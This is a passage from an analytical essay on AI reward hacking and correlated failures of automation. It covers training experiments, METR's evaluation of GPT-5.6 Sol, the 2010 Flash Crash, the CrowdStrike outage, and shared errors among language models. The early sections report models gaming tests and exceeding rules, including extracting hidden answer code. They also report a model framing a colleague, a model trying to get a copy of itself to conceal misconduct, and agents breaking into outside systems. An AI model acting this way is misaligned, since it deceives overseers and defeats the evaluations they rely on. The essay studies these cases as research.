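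A more direct remedy is to penalise cheating whenever a check detects it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model on tasks with explicit rules, such as a limit on its use of an outside service. The reward measured real work, but the model could do more work, and so get a higher reward, by exceeding the limit. Breaking the rule could raise the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks. Yet after 128 rounds of training, the model broke the rule and gained reward by doing so in 97.9% of attempts at one type of task.

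Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty λ from the reward whenever the model broke a rule. In theory, obeying becomes the best strategy once

λ > V_s − V_c

where V_s is the highest reward available by breaking a rule and V_c the highest available without breaking one. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. On 32 unfamiliar tasks whose requirements changed along the way, a model trained with a penalty of 1 finished without breaking a rule 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for one trained only on the work. Both completed all the work. The penalty was less effective on violations that a model had already learned, which it only partly removed.

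The method needs a check that reliably detects violations. Shen could build one because he had built the whole environment. Anthropic can't count on catching every trick in its own training, and The Decoder reports that the company gives Claude permission to cheat as a backstop in case some cheating goes undetected.

### How often current models cheat

Most of these experiments were designed to teach models to cheat, so their cheating rates don't measure how often released models cheat. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published better evidence in June 2026 from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbade. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

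METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it published no percentage. It added that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating:

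| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The differences are so large because the longest tasks matter most. If a model honestly solves four of ten long tasks, cheats on four and fails two, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is shorter than these tasks at a 40% success rate, but at 80% it is longer than any task in the test, so METR has to extrapolate.

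Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the figures reliable. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 was not far ahead of its rivals. Reward hacking had therefore undermined a measure people use to decide how dangerous a model might be.

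In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, which it suspected was due to better training environments. But it said that reducing reward hacking during training was becoming harder.

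### A broken proxy or a different goal

Christiano has argued that no clean line separates a broken proxy from a system that no longer pursues it. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) gives an example from the broken-proxy end of that range. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded a legal model for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether its answers were right. The answers grew until they filled the available space, which often left no room for the required yes or no. Accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%. Sahoo and Shenk did not test for wider misconduct, and the result can be explained without a new goal, since the model produced what the score rewarded.

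Shen's model is harder to classify. The reward accurately measured how much work the model did, but not whether it had permission to do it that way. We could call the reward an incomplete proxy or say that the model had learned to disregard its instructions when doing so earned more reward, since both descriptions fit its behaviour.

In Anthropic's experiment, the later misconduct included acts that had never earned the model any reward. Framing a colleague, for example, doesn't help a program pass its tests. Over-optimisation explains how the model learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct needs a further explanation, such as a change of character or a new goal. The experiment supports part of Christiano's claim, because one fault in the reward can lead to both kinds of failure without any separate mistake by the developers.

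Researchers can still sometimes tell the two apart by removing the reward and seeing whether the behaviour continues. This becomes difficult when a model takes its evaluators into account. The customer-service model refused the hackers partly because it expected a bad grade. A model that pursued only good grades would also have refused, as would a model with plans of its own that was waiting for a safer opportunity.

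The distinction also affects the remedy. Sahoo and Shenk could repair their reward by adding a score for correct answers. Anthropic could close the loopholes in its programming tests, but a model that had already changed might keep misbehaving elsewhere, as Anthropic's did even after training on human feedback.

The scenarios used to detect misconduct are artificial. In the framing test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that one more compliance violation by a human manager would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. This gives the model a motive, a victim and an opportunity all at once, which rarely happens at work. Golechha and colleagues also found that some models reasoned explicitly that they were in a test, and behaved well in every such case. Artificial tests can therefore understate misconduct as well as exaggerate it. The scenarios are harder to dismiss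 after a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems while looking for solutions to a test.

A harder objection for Christiano's account is that misconduct in a test is not the same as a lasting drive for influence. His argument about selection concerns systems that behave well only while people can correct them. The models that Dubiński and colleagues studied also behaved well in some conditions and badly in others, but the triggers were superficial, and a system seeking influence would have no reason to wait for them. In one experiment, a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes gave harmful answers to questions about fishing trips.

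METR reported more worrying signs in GPT-5.6 Sol, including incidents shared by OpenAI in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was still reassured that the misconduct was obvious enough to detect, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. It said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might only have learned to hide it.

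## Two failures of ordinary automation: the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

Anthropic's experiment involved one model at a time, but the sudden breakdown Christiano described requires many automated systems to fail together. Nobody has seen advanced AI systems do this on the scale he feared, but simpler programs have failed together on a large scale. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share prices down and back up in just over half an hour. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. None of this software was seeking influence, and people recovered from both failures.

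### What happened on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract traded electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so one was then worth a little over $50,000. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) is the official account, written by staff of the US futures and securities regulators. Markets were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The sale took about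 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours because people and several programs had taken prices into account.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the total stayed below 6,000 even when slower firms that also bought and resold contracts during the day were included. Yet as prices fell, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

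Most of the difference went to traders who could offset their purchases in other markets. Many were probably arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the falling E-mini contracts and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

High-frequency traders, meanwhile, were reselling contracts to one another. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

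The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before 2:45:28. By then, unfilled buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Some firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved abnormally, which left few real buyers. The best remaining offers were sometimes placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). At one point Apple traded for almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below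 those at 2:40.

The Dow Jones index had lost about 1,000 points, but by 3:08 the E-mini was close to its earlier price and most share prices had returned to normal. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### How trading volume misled the selling program

The program used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity, which is how easily someone can trade a large amount without moving the price much. A busy market usually has many willing buyers, so it can absorb more sales. On 6 May, however, much of the extra volume came from traders trading the same contracts among themselves. Volume rose while buyers disappeared, and the program sold more in response. According to Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014), this "hot potato" trading sped up the sale.

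The finance professor Timothy Johnson had warned about volume as a proxy in general. He said in a University of Illinois News Bureau article that people usually consider a high-volume market healthy, but high volume can mask a dangerous loss of liquidity.

An example with invented numbers shows how the program could feed on its own sales. Suppose that unrelated traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and that intermediaries resell each contract from the program k times within the same minute. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are:

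0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + k)s]

The program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute if intermediaries resell none of the contracts, and at about 1,960 if they resell each one five times. If they resell each contract more than about ten times, the program's sales grow every minute until the order is finished, even though no new buyer has arrived.

This was partly extremal Goodhart, because a relationship that held in ordinary markets failed in an extreme one. It was also partly causal Goodhart, because the program's own orders raised the volume it was measuring. The program followed a fixed rule that relied on a bad measure. It did not search for ways to raise volume, so this was not over-optimisation in the sense of the reward-model experiments. A proxy can therefore do serious damage under almost no optimisation pressure if it controls a large enough action.

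CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the regulators' emphasis on the program, pointing out that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The program's target was 9%, but of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier volume would be only 4.5% of the later volume. The program could therefore have been selling faster while its share of the market shrank. Even so, other traders did most of the selling during those minutes.

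### Who or what caused the crash

Waddell & Reed denied that its trades had been disruptive. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, its 75,000 contracts were about 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. But a day's total is a poor guide to how many buyers remained at 2:45, and the company's change in position that day was the largest by any E-mini trader that year.

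In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London. They charged him with contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them. FIA (2015), a futures industry trade association, reports the allegation that his orders gave a false impression of supply and demand. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. In 2020, a judge gave him a year of home detention instead of jail because he had helped the government find other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

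Aldrich and his co-authors thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. Sarao's orders were far from current prices, and in their data such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They found that the evidence fitted the regulators' explanation, a badly executed large sale in an unsettled market. They could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to Sarao's orders, because outsiders cannot see how those programs worked. They added that the market would be alarmingly fragile if one small trader could do so much damage.

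In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Zhou Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld suggesting that markets became disconnected just before the crash. Prices for the same shares no longer matched across exchanges, and the shares that first showed this problem were the first to crash. Without arbitrageurs to connect the markets, a seller in one market had to rely on the buyers there. Yueshen and Menkveld found that Waddell & Reed sold most of its contracts after the markets disconnected, and they estimate that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million because of bad prices. Yueshen still considers the true cause of the crash unknown.

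High-frequency traders probably did not start the crash. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2011), an early version of the study, concluded that they did not trigger it but made it worse. The later version emphasises that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Both findings can be true. Selling 2,000 contracts to get back to a small holding is harmless when thousands of buyers are waiting. High-frequency traders did this shortly before the pause, when few buyers were left, and the price fell further, even though every program may have been working as its owner intended.

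### Circuit breakers and their later record

The five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move or just before one. CME's version stopped trading when the next trades would have moved the E-mini outside a range of six index points, or a little over half a percent. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction that set a new price.

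The timing suggests that the pause ended the crash in the E-mini, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation. Reports of some SPY trades had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Buyers could have returned because of the pause, the labels or both.

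The stock market's circuit breaker did not trigger that day because it required the Dow to fall by at least 10%. In May 2010, the SEC said it was working with exchanges on limits for individual shares. According to Compliance Week, the proposal was to pause trading in certain shares if their price moved by 10% or more in five minutes. Exchanges began using this rule in June.

In 2013 regulators started to replace it with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. They also banned placeholder quotes far from the market price and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now usually stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

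These rules did not end sudden crashes. On 24 August 2015, the new price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, whose prices should follow the shares they hold. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two in line, but could not do so reliably while trading in the funds or the shares kept stopping. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

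China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before prices reached the limit, and their selling pushed prices closer to it. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it.

The American rules worked more smoothly in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus pandemic set off the 7% breaker on four days. The market reopened each time, though on 16 March it closed 12% down. The breaker gave investors time to think, but prices were falling for a real reason that a pause could not remove. A pause is most useful when the failure comes from the speed or confusion of trading, as it largely did in 2010. Researchers have since built simulated markets with language-model traders, whose weaknesses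 may be different.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small data files that describe new methods of attack. It released a faulty one at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024.

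The company explained the fault in a root-cause analysis that August. The file contained a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but the part of Falcon that read it received only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had allowed any value in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike checked new files before release, but its checking software was also written on the assumption that all 21 pieces would be available, so the check shared the file's mistake, much as OpenAI's A/B test had shared the bias of its training signal.

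CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft. The effects were large because Falcon's customers are mostly organisations that provide services to many people. Airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters and some emergency call centres lost computers they needed. Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights on the first day. In Britain, many family doctors could not use their usual system for appointments and patient records.

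Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of these losses. The estimate omits smaller firms, other countries and any harm to patients. Delta Air Lines put its own cost at about $500 million.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but most of the machines that had crashed could not fetch the correction because they loaded the bad file and crashed again every time they started. Some recovered after repeated restarts because they downloaded the corrected file before crashing again. For most of the others, somebody had to start the machine in a limited mode, delete the file and restart. Many organisations had encrypted their disks, so their staff also needed a 48-digit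 recovery key for each computer. Some of these organisations had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too.

Ordinary security measures had made the repair harder. Falcon starts early so that malicious software cannot get in first, and encryption stops thieves from altering a disk. Even so, CrowdStrike reported on 25 July that 97% of its Windows installations were back online.

### What staged release can catch

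CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to run an older version of Falcon's main program, which let them wait while others discovered faults in the newer one. This choice didn't apply to the data files, which went to everyone at about the same time, including customers who had chosen to wait.

Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released such files in stages, starting with a small group and moving to larger ones if no problems appear. Customers can also decide when and where to accept the files. The company corrected the faulty count and added a check that stops Falcon from reading outside the permitted memory.

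If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and had stopped the release when they crashed, 85,000 computers would have needed repair instead of 8.5 million. A few dozen test machines might have been enough to reveal the fault, because it appeared almost immediately. But releasing a file in stages delays protection against new attacks for the customers who receive it last, so a security company can't wait for weeks at each stage.

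Staged release also depends on the fault appearing while only a small group has the update. A program that fails only on a particular date, or only during a war, could pass every stage and then fail everywhere. The same problem would arise with AI systems that behaved well only while people could correct them, since they would behave well while only the first 1% of users had them.

### Contagion and common cause compared

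The Flash Crash spread mainly by contagion, as traders reacted to one another's sales and arbitrageurs passed the fall in futures prices on to shares. The CrowdStrike outage had a common cause, because all the computers that crashed had received the same file.

The two failures therefore need different remedies. In 2010, releasing the selling program in stages would have done little good, because it was already behaving as designed and only one company was using it for this sale. A mixture of trading strategies might have helped if some firms had been willing to hold more contracts for longer. In 2024, circuit breakers between companies would have done little unless they had blocked the update itself. A mixture of security products would have helped, and Mac and Linux computers did escape the faulty file.

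Both cases involved a shared weakness as well as contagion. In the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders shared a weakness because all of them avoided large holdings. The CrowdStrike outage also caused some contagion inside organisations. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for matching crews to flights could not keep up with so many changes. Even after staff had repaired many of the computers, crews were in the wrong cities and more flights could not leave.

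Of the three sources of correlated failure, only a shared motive to change behaviour is missing from these cases. Chinese investors in 2016 came closest to having one, since they all had the same reason to sell before the market closed.

### Why people recovered, and what could prevent it

CrowdStrike's recovery was helped by knowing which file was at fault and having a working version to restore. But knowing the cause can't have been essential to recovery in general, because the Flash Crash ended in about 36 minutes and researchers were still arguing about its cause years later. Traders only needed to see that a good company's shares were worth more than a cent. A quick pause was not always enough either. Withdrawing the faulty file stopped the CrowdStrike outage from growing, but the long repair had barely begun.

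In both cases, the failure left many people and systems able to function. In 2010, investors had money to buy cheap shares, and the exchanges had records that let them cancel absurd trades. In 2024, more than 99% of Windows machines had not crashed, the electricity and telephone networks were largely working, and technicians knew how to start a computer in a limited mode. Nurses and airline staff could do some of their work on paper, but staff might be much less able to do so after decades of relying on automation.

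As a rough calculation, if each of the 8.5 million machines took 15 minutes to repair and 50,000 technicians shared the work, each technician would need a little over five eight-hour days. A failure a hundred times larger would affect 850 million machines and take the same technicians about 530 working days each. More people could learn the procedure, so the real delay would probably be much shorter. But they would need instructions, recovery keys and transport, and at that scale the computers needed to provide these might have failed too.

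Stopping the failing system also has to be safe. A stock exchange can close for five seconds, or overnight, without much harm, but pausing an electricity grid or an intensive care unit would require a backup that keeps the service running. The computers that crashed in 2024 had already stopped, and that stoppage caused the damage in hospitals and airports.

Finally, neither system resisted repair. The selling program finished its order and stopped. The faulty file stayed deleted, and the same few steps worked on millions of machines. Falcon loaded early in startup, which made repairs harder, but it did so consistently, so technicians could plan for it. If the software had changed its behaviour in response to each repair, they could not have relied on a single set of instructions.

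A catastrophic version of these failures could therefore have a known cause and even begin with a successful pause. It would have to leave people without enough working equipment, skill or authority to restore essential services before the damage became permanent. Ordinary faults could do this only if they disabled nearly everything for a long time, which is difficult because the computers in use vary so much. If automated systems resisted by undoing repairs, a much smaller outage could become a lasting one.

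## Language models that err and act together

Mac and Linux computers escaped the CrowdStrike outage because they ran different software. Competition between AI companies might protect people in a similar way, but only if the companies' models make different mistakes. Researchers have looked for mistakes that models share when they answer exam questions and act in simulated markets. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together in a real attack.

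### Why raw agreement misleads

Counting how often two models give the same answer makes accurate models look alike even when their mistakes are unrelated, because they agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, compared with 25% for two models with 50% accuracy.

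They propose a measure called CAPA, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than this, and a higher κ means they share more mistakes.

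Suppose each question has four options. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on about 81% of questions by chance, so κ is 0 if they match on 81%. Two models with 50% accuracy would match on about 33% by chance. If they match on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.55. The accurate pair has higher raw agreement, but only the weaker pair shares mistakes more often than expected by chance.

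CAPA also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option, not just its final choice. On a two-option question, if one model gives A a 51% chance and another gives it 49%, they choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost identical.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) use a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among the questions that both models get wrong, they count how often the wrong answers match. Shared correct answers can't inflate this figure, but it leaves out how often both models fail the same question. Two models that each fail 100 questions out of 1,000 might fail only five of the same ones and match on all five, for a score of 100%. Another such pair might fail 80 of the same questions and match on 40, for a score of only 50%, even though these two models would be much worse backups for each other.

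Matching wrong answers matter more when people compare models' answers or take a majority vote. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, it wins the vote, whereas if all three answers differ, people can at least see that they need to check.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the other, called HELM, run by Stanford University.

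| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matches if wrong answers were random | Average matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, gave the same wrong answer more often than if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Some of the closest pairs were hard to predict. A model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection. Both missed about 22% of the test questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained very little.

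Models from the same company or with the same base architecture tended to match more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was about 5 points.

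Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups shared more mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and models with a very different internal design were not a clear exception. The two studies are not fully independent because both used data from the same leaderboard. Their newest models are now well over a year old.

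The reason accurate models share mistakes is less clear. They may have learned the same false things from the same data. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers would. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model may prefer a wrong answer that is close to the right one. Neither study compared the models with people taking the same tests.

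Faulty answer keys could produce part of the trend too. Suppose the key is wrong for 200 questions out of 10,000, and two strong models both give the true answer to all 200. The test records 200 matching errors. If the models also share 300 real errors and match on half of them, they match on 350 of 500 recorded errors, or 70%. Two weaker models that share 3,000 real errors and also match on half would match on at most 53% overall. The stronger pair looks more alike only because faulty questions make up a larger share of its recorded errors. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the main explanation but does not rule out faulty keys.

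### Choosing applicants and checking other models

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The models' ratings differed from a human's in similar ways, and these differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of this correlation could come from the human, because an unusual human rating would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

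The researchers used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms each chose applicants at random, 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm instead picked one of the 20 models at random to choose for it, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, they would choose the same people, and 75% would get none. Some of those rejected may have been poor candidates, so the figures don't measure how many people the models treated unfairly.

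Correlation was not always harmful. When each firm could hire only one person, the firms got the best candidates by using the newest models. These were more alike than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. In a safety check, however, a second model is useful only if it detects what the first one missed.

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. Without an answer key, the grader judges each answer against its own, so it approves any mistake it shares. Suppose a grader gets 80 questions right out of 100 and another model gets 60, including 58 that the grader also gets right. Both are wrong on 18 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those. The grader approves 58 correct answers and 12 incorrect ones, so it gives the model a score of 70% instead of 60%. Kim and colleagues found this inflation whenever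 the grader was more accurate than the model it graded, especially if both came from the same company. Graders also scored models more accurate than themselves too low, because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade the answers of 39 models to 8,707 open-ended questions. One grader, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Meta model at 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Qwen model got only 41% right and the Meta model 51%. All nine graders gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The models' accuracy explained some of this, but after the researchers controlled for it, the correlation between score and similarity to the grader was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

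Models also learned less from each other when they were similar. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before this training.

The automated inspectors that Christiano described could also approve the same dangerous plan because none of them recognised the danger, even if none sought influence. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. To test for causation, researchers would need to make a model less like its grader without making it less capable, and they don't yet know how.

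### Language models trading in a simulated market

Shared mistakes can build up in a market because each trade changes the price that everyone else sees, whereas an answer to one exam question doesn't change the next question. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by having language models trade.

They divided each model's orders into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. If the price is $100 and a model has information that the asset is worth $120, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash. This part isn't necessarily a mistake, since a careful trader might buy less when prices are volatile.

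Non-corrective trades mostly cancel out if traders make them independently. If the traders' non-corrective parts are correlated, some of the effect remains however many traders there are. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's non-corrective part and ρ the average correlation between traders. The variance of the average across N traders is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and found that the variance was 0.021 for a single model and that adding models could not reduce it below 0.010. Eight independent models would have reduced the variance to about 0.003, but with the correlation they found, eight models reduce it only to about 0.011.

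Pairs of more capable models had more highly correlated non-corrective trades. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general rankings unrelated to trading. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the ranking. Capability was a strong predictor, while coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. They conclude that two capable models from different companies are more alike than two weak models from the same company.

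The evidence for that comparison is thin. Seven models make 21 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven the researchers used, only three pairs can have shared a company. With so few, a real effect of company could easily go unnoticed. On one of the rankings, the two models with by far the lowest scores came from different companies, so there was no weak pair from a single company to compare.

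The results from Kim and colleagues' larger samples are mixed. We can use their regressions to compare a stronger pair of models, from different companies and each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, with a weaker pair, from the same company and each one standard deviation below average. On HELM, the stronger pair would match about 20 percentage points more often when both models were wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the weaker pair would match about 1 point more often, and about 9 points more if its models also had the same base architecture. Buying from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee different errors, but a shared origin can still matter a good deal.

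### What happened when the traders received false information

Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. The language models received recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. Other traders, called noise traders, bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. Each market used copies of a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small model from Google's Gemini 2.0 family.

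When the information was honest, replacing noise traders with language models kept the price closer to the true value. In markets with no noise traders, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini was the least capable of the three on both rankings, but it traded most aggressively whenever it saw a gap, which corrected the price faster. Traders who all react the same way can therefore make a market more accurate if their information is honest.

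The researchers then gave every trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. The average error now rose with the share of language models among the traders. In markets with no noise traders, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders alone.

Suppose the true value jumps to 120 while the price is still 100. A trader that thinks an estimate of 120 is 25% too high will value the asset at 96 and sell when it should buy. With neutral comments, every order from the language models moved the price in the right direction. With false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable model.

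The damage depends heavily on the size of the lie. If every trader follows the comments exactly, the price will settle at about 80 when the true value is 100. Noise traders can't be misled because they don't read anything, so they are an easy group to beat on this test. Human traders would have been a fairer comparison, since they might also believe eight commentators who all agreed.

The scenarios suggest that capable models from different companies trade similarly, but each simulated market contained only one model. The experiment therefore can't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false comments, or whether greater similarity between companies' models makes a market less stable.

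### How feedback could make shared errors worse

In this simulation, trading could not change the asset's true value. In a real economy it sometimes can, because a company whose share price falls may find it harder to borrow, and its business may suffer as a result. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, include this feedback in a theoretical model of a market. They define:

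r = φρβ/λ′ and M = 1/(1 − r)

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, and ρ measures how far their AI systems share the same errors. The feedback β is the fraction of a price error that passes into the true value, and λ′ is how much trading moves the price. M is the factor by which extreme losses grow.

M has this form because each error causes a smaller one, which causes another. If r is 0.25, an initial error of 100 leads to further errors of 25, 6.25 and so on, for a total of about 133. The total would be twice the initial error if r were 0.5, and ten times the initial error if r were 0.9. A small increase in r therefore raises the total much more when r is already high.

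If β is 0, then M is 1, and shared errors alone make the market more volatile but don't multiply extreme losses. Meng and Chen also model how fund managers who rely on AI gradually get worse at judging investments themselves, which makes returning to human judgement less attractive the longer they wait. In the simulation, the move to widespread AI use took about eight years and the return took more than 15. The difference depends on how fast skills are assumed to fade, but the mechanism resembles the dependency that Clarke thought could make a slow failure permanent.

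Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The estimate of β is especially uncertain. It is based on how long prices differ from analysts' estimates of value, and Meng and Chen accept that this persistence may partly reflect investors learning sensibly from prices.

Their claim that risk accelerates as more investors adopt AI has another problem. It depends on λ′ falling, which they describe as a loss of market depth. But they define λ as the inverse of market depth, so a fall should mean the market can absorb larger trades, which would normally make it more stable.

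The real data come from the quarterly reports that large American investment managers file on their holdings. Meng and Chen compared portfolios on a scale from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical proportions. They date the arrival of modern AI in fund management to late 2016. Average similarity was 0.089 from 2013 until then, and 0.100 from then until the end of 2022. It rose to 0.131 during the coronavirus crisis of 2020. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings grew from 38% to 52%.

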